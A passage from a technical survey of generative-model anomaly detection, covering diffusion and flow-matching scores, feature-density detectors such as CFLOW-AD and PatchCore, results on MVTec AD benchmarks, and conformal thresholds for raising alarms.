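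Correcting for complexity helps little when normal images and anomalies are equally complex. Compressed size alone separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.483, which is about chance. Serrà and colleagues report 0.736 for their full score with Glow, but they compared the anomalies with training images instead of held-out ones. By the same measure, CIFAR-10's test images scored 0.618 when they should have scored 0.5, so overfitting accounts for part of the result. With a PixelCNN-type model, CIFAR-100 scored 0.535 and CIFAR-10's test images scored 0.514, which leaves almost no detection. Some overlap is unavoidable because both datasets contain animals and vehicles.

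Li and colleagues designed Resultant to avoid losses on the easy pairs. It adds a complexity term that peaks at the usual complexity of the normal data, so it penalises images that are too simple or too complex. It also replaces the VAE's fixed Gaussian over codes with a distribution fitted to the codes of normal data. In their tests it never did worse than plain likelihood, and it raised the AUROC for faces against CIFAR-10 from 0.572 to 0.712. Their theoretical argument is about the gap between average scores, which can widen without improving the AUROC if the scores also become more spread out.

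## Scores from diffusion and flow-matching models

Diffusion and flow-matching models generate far more convincing images than older flows and VAEs, but they can still assign anomalies likelihoods as high as those of normal data. A detector can also use these models to score an input without a likelihood, either by restoring a noisy copy of the input and measuring what changed, or by checking the network's prediction at points between noise and data.

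### Adding noise and removing it

A typical diffusion model has 1,000 noise levels. At level $t$, the noisy version of an image $x_0$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first level to almost 0 at the last. A network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$.

To detect anomalies, the model denoises a copy of the test image with an intermediate level of noise added, instead of starting from pure noise. Because it was trained only on normal images, it should fill in normal content wherever the noise has hidden the original. The squared difference between the restored and original images then shows where the anomaly is.

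Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, compare the noise level to the code length of an autoencoder, because both limit how much of the input gets through. Unlike the code length, the noise level is something an engineer can change without retraining the model.

### Too little noise or too much

On a common schedule, level 250 multiplies the image by 0.72 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.69. If a lesion is 0.5 brighter than the tissue around it, the difference shrinks to 0.36, which the noise easily hides in a single pixel. But if the lesion covers 20 by 20 pixels, the noise in its average brightness has a standard deviation of only 0.69/20, or 0.035. The difference is still about ten times that, so the network can restore the lesion along with the healthy tissue.

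Level 750 multiplies the image by only 0.06, which would hide the lesion and every healthy structure of similar size and contrast. Wyatt, Leach and colleagues (2022) found in *AnoDDPM* that the model then produced a completely different brain.

AnoDDPM replaces Gaussian noise with simplex noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, and adds together six versions of it from coarse to fine. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all spatial scales, whereas most of the contrast in natural images is in large structures. The coarse versions of simplex noise disrupt large lesions without requiring a very high noise level.

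Wyatt and colleagues trained AnoDDPM, a diffusion model, on brain scans of 100 healthy volunteers and tested it on 22 scans with tumours. They used the squared difference between each scan and the model's reconstruction to pick out tumour pixels. AnoDDPM had an AUROC of 0.863 with simplex noise and 0.601 with Gaussian noise. f-AnoGAN reached 0.789, though it worked on smaller sections of the scans. The best version of AnoDDPM had a Dice score of only 0.383, so it outlined the tumours poorly.

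They chose level 250 by testing different levels on this dataset, which requires labelled tumours. Two large tumours needed very different levels, so size alone does not determine the best level. The restorations also changed healthy anatomy, and some gained a ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, in slices where none belonged. Kim (2025) shows the same problem in an industrial image, where the model repaired a broken part but also deformed undamaged regions that naturally vary a lot.

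Graham and colleagues avoid choosing a level by using 100 of them, spaced evenly from 10 to 1,000. They measure each restoration by its mean squared error and by LPIPS, a distance between the internal features of an image classifier, which agrees better with human judgements of similarity. They then subtract the average for held-out normal images at that level, divide by the standard deviation, and average all 200 results:

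$$A(x) = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{t}\left(\frac{m_t - \bar m_t}{s_t} + \frac{l_t - \bar l_t}{r_t}\right)$$

Here $m_t$ is the squared error and $l_t$ is the LPIPS distance, $\bar m_t$ and $\bar l_t$ are their averages over normal inputs, and $s_t$ and $r_t$ are their standard deviations. The standardisation matters because errors are large at high noise levels even for normal inputs.

Running every denoising step from every starting level would take 50,500 network evaluations per image. A faster sampler reduces this to 5,050, which is still a lot for one score. Graham and colleagues report better detection than both reconstruction methods and corrected flow likelihoods, on small photographs and on medical images. For their single-level comparison, they replaced simplex noise with Gaussian noise because simplex noise was worse for detecting whole anomalous images. The best noise for finding a lesion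 may therefore not be the best for rejecting an unsuitable image.

*AutoQC-Bench* directly compares diffusion models with a GAN for quality control in microscopy. Its training set contains 8,233 acceptable images of migrating human immune cells. Its test set has 100 acceptable images, some of them of mouse cells, and 48 with faults such as air bubbles, dust or blur. The diffusion models did better than f-AnoGAN (the GAN), an autoencoder and a VAE.

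The best method was a diffusion model that adds noise to one patch at a time and restores it using the clean image around it. A high noise level does less harm this way because the surroundings still show what the patch should look like. However, the ranking is based on only 48 faulty images, so small differences between methods would mean little. The recommended threshold also comes from a validation set with labelled faults, which many users won't have.

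### Estimating the noise level or following the path

Diffusion time estimation, which Livernoche and others proposed in 2023, scores an input without restoring it. A network learns to estimate how much noise was added to normal data. Its estimate for a test input is the anomaly score, on the assumption that an anomaly resembles normal data with a lot of added noise.

In $d$ dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves a point by about $\sigma\sqrt d$. An input at distance $r$ from the nearest normal point therefore appears to contain noise with standard deviation of about $r/\sqrt d$, so the score reflects Euclidean distance. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, brightening every value by 0.1 corresponds to noise of 0.1. Damaging a patch of 5 by 5 pixels by 0.5 per value corresponds to noise of only 0.08, so the harmless brightening gets a higher score than the damage.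 A trained network might rank the two differently, because neither change looks like Gaussian noise, but its estimates would then be extrapolations.

DiffPath, which Heng, Thiery and Soh proposed in 2024, measures how quickly an input's path to noise changes and how much it bends. It uses the path rather than the endpoint because diffusion models map even anomalies roughly to Gaussian noise.

DiffPath's results show how easily image preparation can inflate a score. *The Signal in the Noise* describes a test with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and celebrity faces as anomalies. The face pictures have a higher resolution, so one dataset has to be resized. When the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged, which blurs them, DiffPath had an AUROC of 0.999, mostly because it was detecting the blur. When the faces were shrunk instead, its AUROC was 0.502.

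### Comparing two velocities

A flow-matching network predicts the velocity that carries noise to normal data. To score a test input $y$, draw a noise vector $\epsilon$, go part of the way along the straight line from $\epsilon$ to $y$, and compare the network's prediction there with the velocity of the line itself:

$$\left\|v_\theta(x_t, t) - (y - \epsilon)\right\|^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\epsilon + ty$$

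The line leads to the test input, anomaly included, while the network's prediction leads towards normal data.

As a small example, suppose that normal points lie on the diagonal $y = x$ and follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 along it. Halfway along the path, at a point $(a, b)$, the best prediction is $(b-a,\ a-b)$. Any offset from the diagonal must be noise, so the prediction removes it. Along the diagonal, noise and data have the same spread, so their expected difference is zero. The calculation below uses the noise vector (0.4, 0) for a normal point and an anomaly.

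| | Normal point (0.5, 0.5) | Anomaly (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway point | (0.45, 0.25) | (0.45, −0.25) |
| Predicted velocity | (−0.2, 0.2) | (−0.7, 0.7) |
| Straight-line velocity | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, −0.5) |
| Squared gap | 0.18 | 2.08 |

The gap depends on the noise. Averaged over all noise vectors, it is 1.5 for the normal point and 3 for the anomaly. But it is about 4.9 for (1.4, 1.4), a normal point two standard deviations from the centre, so the average gives a rare normal point a higher anomaly score than the anomaly. The smallest gap over many noise vectors is more useful here because it approaches 0 for both normal points and never falls below 2 for the anomaly.

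The ideal velocity field also detects the anomaly at (100, 100), which a linear autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. The average gap there is about 20,000, and no remotely plausible noise vector brings it near zero. A trained network might do worse because it has to extrapolate that far out.

#### Flow Mismatching

Chen uses this gap to find defects in photographs of products. The method, Flow Mismatching, draws ten noise images and evaluates the network at ten times for each. At every pixel and time it keeps the smallest of the ten gaps, then averages over times with weight $t^2$:

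$$H(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t} t^2 \min_{k}\left\|v_\theta(x_t^{(k)},t)_i - (y-\epsilon^{(k)})_i\right\|^2$$

$H(i)$ is the score of pixel $i$. The score for the whole image is the highest pixel score plus the average of the top 1% of pixel scores.

On the industrial photographs of MVTec AD, Flow Mismatching reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.77 for the GAN detector CBiGAN in 2020. Neither used a pretrained network. The best older method in Chen's comparison scored 0.985, only 0.002 below Flow Mismatching. The lead was larger on VisA, a collection of 12 product types, where Flow Mismatching scored 0.980 and the runner-up 0.948. Chen took the older methods' results at their published settings instead of rerunning them under matched conditions.

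A fairer comparison on MVTec AD used the same flow-matching network to restore the image and measured the reconstruction error. This method scored 0.966, so comparing velocities seems to help. The default model also takes the product category as an input, which is realistic on a production line where the operator knows the product.

#### One-step contraction

TCCM, a 2025 detector for tabular data, trains a network to predict a velocity that moves normal rows towards the origin instead of towards noise. The correct velocity for a row $x$ is $-x$, and the score, which takes one network evaluation to compute, measures how far the prediction is from $-x$.

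The weakness is that reversing the sign of an input is easy to learn, and a network that learned to do it for every input would give anomalies a score of zero, as would an autoencoder that copies everything. This may explain why TCCM scored only 0.639 on MVTec AD when Chen adapted it to images with a large convolutional network, though this is far from its intended use.

*Flow-CAD* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) keeps the noise and uses the velocity gap to find table rows that don't fit their context. In a power plant, for example, pressure and temperature may each be typical for the current operating mode while their combination is not. Flow-CAD divides the gap in each column by that column's typical spread and caps the result at 10, so that one extreme value can't dominate the score. It then sums the results over all columns to get the score, and an analyst can use the individual column values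 to see which measurements to inspect. Across 20 datasets, Flow-CAD had the best average rank among 14 methods.

#### Recovering a normal counterpart in one step

*Flownomaly* describes a detector for factories that have only a few flawless examples of a product. It works on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and trains a small flow-matching network on the features of normal image patches. At test time it adds noise to each patch's features and estimates the clean version in one step:

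$$\hat x = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The score is $\|y-\hat x\|^2$. For the anomaly in the two-dimensional example, $\hat x$ is (0.1, 0.1), which lies on the diagonal, and the score is 0.52. This is a quarter of the velocity gap of 2.08, because $y - \hat x$ equals $1-t$ times the difference between the two velocities. Flownomaly and Flow Mismatching therefore measure the same thing at any one time $t$, although one restores the input and the other doesn't. They differ in what they apply this measure to and in how many time points and noise draws they combine.

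The choice of $t$ involves the same trade-off as in AnoDDPM. Near $t=0$ the recovered version is just the average normal patch, and near $t=1$ it is the input itself. Flownomaly chooses $t$ without any anomalies, by maximising

$$C(t) = \frac{G(t)}{F(t)+\delta}$$

$G$ measures how strongly the difference between input and recovery responds to small changes in a normal patch. $F$ is the average of the largest 1% of normal scores, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A good $t$ makes small deviations detectable while keeping the highest normal scores low. The criterion assumes that small changes in random directions represent defects reasonably well.

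With a single normal image per product, the AUROC was 0.978 on MVTec AD and 0.953 on VisA, the latter 0.021 higher than the strongest competing method. Removing the noise in many steps instead of one brought no improvement. Much of this performance probably comes from DINOv2, since no network could learn a product's normal variation from one photograph alone.

The methods differ greatly in how often they run their generative network:

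| Method | What it measures | Network evaluations per input |
|---|---|---|
| AnoDDPM | Change after one restoration | 250 |
| Graham and colleagues' method | Change after 100 restorations | 5,050 |
| Flow Mismatching | Velocity gap in pixels | 100 |
| Flow-CAD | Velocity gap in table columns | 256 |
| TCCM | Deviation from contraction | 1 |
| Flownomaly | Change after one-step recovery | 1, after running DINOv2 |

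Flow Mismatching can also run with two noise draws and two time points, which takes only four evaluations. It then processes 86 images per second, but with some loss of accuracy. Running time doesn't depend only on the number of evaluations. Flownomaly evaluates a small network once, but DINOv2 first has to process the whole image.

### The likelihood paradox persists

A flow-matching model also gives a log-likelihood. Following the velocities backwards from an input $x$ leads to a noise vector $z$, and

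$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(z) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{div}\,v_\theta(x_t,t)\,dt$$

Here $p_0$ is the standard Gaussian density, and the divergence measures how fast the flow expands the space around the path. The integral has the same role as the volume term in a coupling-layer flow.

Likelihoods from flow-matching models fail in the same way as those from older flows. *The Signal in the Noise* reports an AUROC of 0.105 for detecting house numbers with a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10, hardly better than the older flows. Likelihood detected added noise perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.20 for blurred photographs and 0.19 for photographs with reduced contrast, because most of these received higher likelihoods than the originals. With celebrity faces as the normal data, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.179, and correcting for file size lowered this to 0.077.

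A detector can also drop the integral and score an input by the density of its noise vector alone. Saravanan, Luo and Madria (2026) do this for windows of sensor readings in *Residual-Tail-Informed Flow Matching for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, using $\tfrac12\|z\|^2$ plus a constant as the score. They found that an ordinary flow-matching model scored rare but valid operating conditions as high as real anomalies. They therefore use a VAE to estimate which training windows are rare and give those windows more weight. On 250 single-sensor series, their method had an AUROC of 0.914, but it flagged 18% of the normal readings when set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

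Velocity scores don't automatically escape the paradox either. Chen shows that the average squared gap, with weight $t^2$, splits into two parts:

$$\frac{t^2}{(1-t)^2}\,D(t) + (1-t)^2 J(t)$$

$D$ is the uncertainty that remains about a test input given its noisy version and the distribution of test inputs. $J$ measures how far that distribution differs from the normal one, and is zero for normal data. Only $J$ helps detection, while $D$ behaves much like the entropy term that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem found in average log-likelihoods, because it is small when the anomalies are similar to one another.

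Suppose the normal data follow a standard Gaussian and the anomalies have half its standard deviation. At $t = 1/2$, the two parts are 0.50 and 0 per dimension for normal data, and 0.20 and 0.11 for the anomalies. The anomalies therefore look more normal than the normal data, with a total of 0.31 against 0.50. MVTec AD and VisA are poor tests of this risk, because a scratched part is usually as complex as a flawless one. Blank or badly out-of-focus images would be a better test.

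### Testing whether the noise looks random

The Gaussian density of a noise vector depends only on its distance from the origin. A vector of 3,072 ones lies at exactly the typical distance, so its density is typical even though it is clearly not random noise. *The Signal in the Noise* therefore proposes testing whether the 3,072 recovered values look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, as they should if the model is accurate and the input is normal. One image supplies enough values for this test.

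The test combines two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic checks whether the recovered values are spread out as Gaussian values would be. If $u_i$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below the $i$-th smallest of the $d$ values, the statistic is

$$A^2 = -d - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[(2i-1)\ln u_i + (2d-2i+1)\ln(1-u_i)\Big]$$

This statistic would reject the vector of ones, but it would not detect that Gaussian noise had been sorted from the top left of the image to the bottom right, because sorting doesn't change the values. The other statistic detects such patterns by splitting the noise into spatial frequencies and dividing the standard deviation of their power by the average power. This ratio is about 1 for independent Gaussian values, and regular patterns raise it by concentrating the power in a few frequencies.

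The test then replaces each statistic with the share of held-out normal images that have a lower value, and uses the larger share as the anomaly score. This adds negligible computation compared with recovering the noise. The table gives AUROCs from the same flow-matching models for this test, plain likelihood, typicality and density of states. The last two both build on the likelihood.

| Normal data / anomalies | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Noise test |
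|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| Faces / house numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| Faces / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| House numbers / faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |

Unlike most corrections to the likelihood, the noise test detects anomalies almost as well as the likelihood itself on dataset pairs where the likelihood already works. It still has difficulty separating faces from CIFAR-10 images. It can also raise false alarms on normal images with large areas of constant background, because these areas leave visible patches in the recovered noise. The likely cause is the network's architecture, which has difficulty turning flat areas into proper noise.

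#### Brain recordings

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) compared the same four scores on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Both had also worked on the noise test. They trained one flow-matching model on two-second recordings from 19 electrodes, then altered test recordings to mimic errors that could happen in a hospital, such as a wrong filter setting or swapped cables.

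| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate (200 Hz instead of 100) | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| 10% of channels shuffled | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrode (Cz) | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Activity below 8 Hz filtered out | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
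| Activity above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

Filtering out fast activity makes a recording smoother, and likelihood then fails almost completely, as it does on blurred photographs. The paradox therefore also occurs outside images. The noise test did best throughout this dataset, but density of states narrowly beat it on two kinds of change in a second dataset.

Bomatter and Gouk also tested whether detection helps a classifier that labels recordings as healthy or abnormal. The classifier's accuracy was 80.5% on unaltered recordings but 67.5% when half of them had the wrong sampling rate. Rejecting recordings with the noise test restored accuracy to 80.7%, with about half of the recordings left. Rejecting low-confidence recordings raised it only to 69.3%, because the classifier often assigned high confidence to altered recordings. On unaltered recordings, rejecting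 those with low confidence removed ambiguous cases and raised accuracy to 83.8%, while the noise test left it almost unchanged.

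## Modelling the density of learned features instead of pixels

Most of the density models described so far take pixels as input. A detector can instead pass each image through a network pretrained on another dataset, usually ImageNet, and fit a density to the network's features, the values its intermediate layers compute. The network usually stays frozen, so only the density model learns from the normal data.

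Pixel models fail partly because they can predict a pixel from its neighbours in almost any smooth image, whatever the image shows. A feature summarises a whole patch and responds to a pattern, such as a texture or part of an outline. In *CFLOW-AD*, Gudovskiy, Ishizaka and Kozuka (2021) prefer features because generative models of pixels tend to capture low-level correlations instead of content. Features can also have far fewer dimensions than the image. Rudolph, Wandt and Rosenhahn's detector DifferNet (*Same Same But DifferNet*, 2020) reduces a 448 by 448 pixel colour image from about 600,000 numbers to 768.

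Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on the coordinates still applies, but the choice of coordinates is now explicit. An engineer who picks a pretrained network assumes that defects change its features more than harmless variation does. The network also discards information because it is not invertible. If a scratched part and a flawless one have the same features, no density model of those features can tell them apart.

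### A single Gaussian

The simplest density for a feature vector $x$ is one Gaussian with the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the normal features. The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The Gaussian's negative log-density is $M(x)^2/2$ plus a constant, so both rank inputs identically.

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula then becomes

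$$M(x)^2 = \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2}{0.19}$$

The point (2, 2) gets a distance of 2.1, while (1, −1) gets 4.5, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is only half as large. Neither feature of (1, −1) is unusual by itself, but the difference between them is 2, and in the normal data that difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45. The distance also grows along the diagonal, so (100, 100), which PCA reconstructs perfectly, gets 103. However, an anomaly whose features lie near the mean still gets a low score.

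Features from convolutional networks are strongly correlated. Rippel, Chavan and colleagues (2021) report in *Transfer Learning Gaussian Anomaly Detection by Fine-tuning Representations* that the combinations of features that vary least among normal images are the ones that reveal anomalies. Further training on normal images alone can destroy these combinations, so most detectors leave the network frozen.

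Estimating $\Sigma$ takes more data than a factory may have. The industrial collection MVTec AD has between 60 and 391 training images per product. With 240 images and 768 features, the estimated matrix has no inverse, because the images' feature vectors vary in at most 239 directions. Rippel and colleagues use shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a simpler matrix that has an inverse. A single Gaussian also fits poorly if a product comes in two distinct variants.

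### From feature maps to an anomaly map

A normalizing flow can fit more complicated shapes, and it includes the Gaussian as a special case. In the two-feature example, dividing the sum and the difference of the features by their standard deviations gives a code whose distance from the origin is $M(x)$.

DifferNet passes three sizes of an image through AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. At each size, it averages each of the 256 final feature maps over the whole image, which gives 768 numbers in total. Eight coupling blocks turn these into a code $z$. Training maximises the likelihood, as in any flow, but the anomaly score is $\|z\|^2/2$ plus a constant, averaged over rotated or otherwise transformed copies of the image. The score therefore omits the volume term, which gave house numbers their high density in the pixel flow that Nalisnick and colleagues tested.

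Averaging over the whole image discards the position of a defect. DifferNet can recover it only roughly, by finding the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. CFLOW-AD scores each location directly:

1. Pass the image through WideResNet-50, a larger ImageNet classifier, and take its feature maps at three depths. Each depth gives a grid with one feature vector per position.
2. Feed each vector to the flow for its depth, along with 128 numbers that encode its position.
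3. Compute the log-likelihood from the resulting code and the volume term.
4. Convert the log-likelihoods to probabilities, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge each grid to the size of the image.
5. Add the three maps and subtract the sum from its maximum, so that high values mark anomalies.

Adding the position raised the pixel-level AUROC from 0.969 to 0.974. Image resolution mattered far more for some products. On transistors, CFLOW-AD scored 0.805 at 512 by 512 pixels and 0.980 at 128 by 128, where each feature vector covers more of the part. Gudovskiy and colleagues report each product at its best resolution, which makes their averages somewhat optimistic.

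CFLOW-AD processes each position separately, whereas FastFlow (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) transforms the whole grid of features at once. Small convolutional networks compute the shifts and stretches in its coupling layers, so the code at each position also depends on neighbouring features. FastFlow computes each position's score from the density of its code, then enlarges the grid of scores into an anomaly map.

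### Several views of one object

A single camera can miss a defect on the far side of an object. *MATCH* (Kruse, Schween and Rosenhahn, 2026) applies flow matching to features from several views. Its main test dataset is Real-IAD, which has about 150,000 images of 30 kinds of product, taken from five viewpoints.

MATCH extracts feature maps at three depths of a frozen WideResNet. The flow-matching network takes the viewpoint as an extra input and learns the velocity from noise to the features of normal images. At test time, MATCH follows the velocities backwards in five steps to recover the noise $x_0$. Like DifferNet, it leaves out the volume term and scores each position by $\|x_0\|^2/2$ plus a constant. An image's score is the highest value on a map that combines the two coarser depths, and an object's score is the highest score among its views. MATCH can therefore detect a defect visible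 from only one side, but it may miss a mismatch between two views that are each plausible on their own.

The full log-likelihood would also include the integral of the divergence along the path. Estimating the divergence requires at least one extra backward pass through the network at every step. Kruse and colleagues found that including this term left the AUROC at 0.912 but cut the speed from 18.8 to 5.4 images per second. The term was only 0.6% of the score's size, perhaps because the learned velocities barely expand or contract the space.

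This result supports the shortcut for these features, but the score is no longer a likelihood. Like other scores based only on the length of the noise vector, it can't detect regular patterns in the noise.

On Real-IAD, MATCH classified single images slightly better than Multi-Flow, a coupling-layer flow for several views (0.912 against 0.903), but classified whole objects slightly worse (0.956 against 0.959). A coupling-layer flow on the same kind of features as MATCH reached only 0.809 on single images, so the type of density model can matter a lot. Kruse and colleagues list an average of 0.893 for PaDiM, which fits a separate Gaussian at each image position, but their results for the 30 products average 0.785.

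MATCH had a high pixel-level AUROC of 0.992, but its average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was only 0.327. Defects occupy few pixels, so false alarms on even a small share of normal pixels can outnumber the correct detections.

### Detectors that fit no density

PatchCore stores feature vectors from patches of normal images, discards near-duplicates, and scores a test patch by its distance to the nearest stored vectors. Kruse and colleagues classify such memory-based methods as density estimation, because distances to neighbours are large where normal data are sparse. But PatchCore does not train a model or compute a likelihood.

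Yu and colleagues compared PatchCore with two flows on MVTec AD, using the same pretrained networks. The table gives the AUROC for classifying images. DeiT and CaiT are vision transformers.

| Pretrained network | PatchCore | CFLOW-AD | FastFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.993 |
| DeiT | 0.965 | 0.956 | 0.987 |
| CaiT | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.994 |

FastFlow leads throughout and PatchCore always beats the other flow, though FastFlow's developers made this comparison themselves. FastFlow was also faster, adding 34 milliseconds per image to the running time of a pretrained WideResNet-50, compared with 159 for PatchCore. On Real-IAD, however, it did worse than RD4AD, a detector that reconstructs features. Kruse and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.793 for FastFlow and 0.893 for RD4AD.

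*Dinomaly* (2024) also reconstructs features. It trains a decoder on normal images to reproduce the features of a pretrained transformer, and uses the mismatch as the anomaly score. A single model trained on all 30 Real-IAD products reached 0.893, compared with 0.875 for MATCH under the same conditions. Its successor, *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025), reached 0.999 on MVTec AD with one model for all 15 categories.

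### How MVTec AD filled up

| Detector | Year | What it does | AUROC on MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANomaly | 2018 | Compares codes of an image and its reconstruction | 0.76 |
| CBiGAN | 2020 | Reconstructs pixels with a GAN | 0.77 |
| DifferNet | 2020 | Fits a flow to features of the whole image | 0.949 |
| CFLOW-AD | 2021 | Fits a flow to patch features | 0.983 |
| PatchCore | 2021 | Stores patch features | 0.991 |
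| FastFlow | 2021 | Fits a flow to patch features | 0.994 |
| Dinomaly2 | 2025 | Reconstructs features | 0.999 |
| MATCH | 2026 | Fits a flow-matching model to patch features | 0.975 |
| Flow Mismatching | 2026 | Compares velocities in pixels | 0.987 |

Rudolph and colleagues' experiments help separate the effect of the features from that of the density model. GANomaly scored 0.762. Measuring the distance to the nearest training image in AlexNet's features, with no generative model, scored 0.839, and fitting a flow to the same features raised this to 0.949. The flow therefore helped a lot when each image had only one feature vector from an old network. With a stronger network, WideResNet-50, and a feature vector for each patch, PatchCore came within 0.002 of FastFlow without using a flow.

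Pretrained features also reduce the amount of normal data a detector needs. *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.964 on MVTec AD from a single normal image per product and 0.989 from 16, without training any network. DifferNet scored 0.873 with 16 images. However, Flow Mismatching does well on this benchmark without pretraining, so the low scores of early GANs and autoencoders were not due to an inherent limit of generative models of pixels.

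Differences near the top of the table mean little because some of the labels are wrong. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*, found real flaws on a screw and a zipper that the annotators had not marked, and argued that correcting such labels would bring the best detectors close to a perfect score. MVTec AD is also easier than inspection on many production lines. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022) criticises its overly consistent lighting, closely aligned objects and shortage of functional defects.

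### The harder benchmark

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025) introduced a replacement for the older collections because leading models often differed by less than one percentage point on them. Its eight categories include heaps of rice, heaps of wall plugs, shiny cans and transparent vials. Some test images have lighting absent from the training data. The labels for two of the test sets are private, so researchers can't tune their detectors on them.

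*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports an AUROC between 0.625 and 0.658 for classifying images on the public test set. INP-Former, which reconstructs an image's features from normal patterns it extracts from the same image, scores 0.997 on the original MVTec AD.

In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on the private sets by pixel-level F1 score, which depends on a fixed threshold.

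| Detector | Approach | Familiar lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Feature memory | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| EfficientAD | Imitation of a pretrained network | 0.154 | 0.080 |
| ISVL | Feature reconstruction, based on INP-Former | 0.538 | 0.514 |
| SuperADD | Feature memory | 0.574 | 0.544 |

The best and worst detectors in the table, SuperADD and PatchCore, use the same basic idea. SuperADD derives from PatchCore but uses a much larger pretrained network, DINOv3, with about 840 million parameters. It also varies the brightness of the training images, sets its threshold from held-out normal images and fills gaps in the marked regions. Some of PatchCore's poor result may come from its threshold, because F1 can be close to zero even when the ranking of pixels is useful.

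SuperADD's scores vary widely between products, which its averages don't show. With familiar lighting, it scored 0.885 on fabric but only 0.116 on cans, and the score for cans fell to 0.004 with mixed lighting. Some scratches on the cans in the public test set are barely visible to a person.

### Defects that the features miss

A network trained on everyday photographs may not respond to the details that matter in another field. *A Survey on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Industrial Images* (Cui, Liu and Lian, 2022) lists this as the main disadvantage of detectors built on ImageNet features. A newer network may not solve this problem. In *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), switching PatchCore from WideResNet to DINOv3 features improved some measures and worsened others. MATCH's AUROC on Real-IAD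 fell from 0.912 to 0.886 when Kruse and colleagues switched it to a small version of DINOv3.

Errors of arrangement are hard to detect even when the features describe every patch well. The company MVTec distinguishes structural anomalies, such as scratches and dents, from logical ones, such as a missing part or a permitted object in the wrong place. When a part is missing, the camera sees the background behind it. If that background also appears in normal images, a memory of normal patches contains a close match for every patch of the faulty image.

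SuperADD often misses empty vials and broken-off pieces of wall plugs. It processes large images in overlapping windows, which improved results on most products, partly by preventing false alarms in empty areas. But each window shows only part of the scene, and results on vials were better without them. MATCH failed to mark the whole of a capsule that had two blue caps instead of one blue and one white, because each cap looked plausible by itself.

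Giving the model each patch's position, as CFLOW-AD does, could reveal some missing parts, because background is unusual where a part normally sits. This works only if the parts are always in the same position, so it does not work for a heap of wall plugs.

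## From a score to an alarm

An anomaly score only ranks inputs. To raise an alarm, a detector needs a threshold, and engineers usually have to set it from normal data alone.

### Setting a threshold from normal data

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to score a calibration set of normal inputs that the model didn't see in training, then pick a value near the top of those scores. With 999 calibration scores, a threshold at the tenth highest flags about 1% of normal inputs. Using training inputs instead would make the threshold too low, because a model usually fits them better than new inputs.

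Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version of this method that comes with a guarantee. If $A$ is the anomaly score and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the calibration inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : A(x_i) \ge A(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration inputs that score at least as high as $x$. (Their paper uses the opposite convention, in which low scores mark anomalies.) If nine of 999 calibration inputs do, the p-value is 10/1000, or 0.01.

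A detector that flags every input with $p(x) \le \alpha$ flags a normal input with probability at most $\alpha$. This holds for any score and any distribution of the data, as long as the new normal input comes from the same process as the calibration inputs. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when ranked with the calibration scores. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so with 99 calibration inputs, a detector with $\alpha$ below 1% never flags anything.

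The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that gave every input a random number would satisfy it too, and would catch almost nothing.

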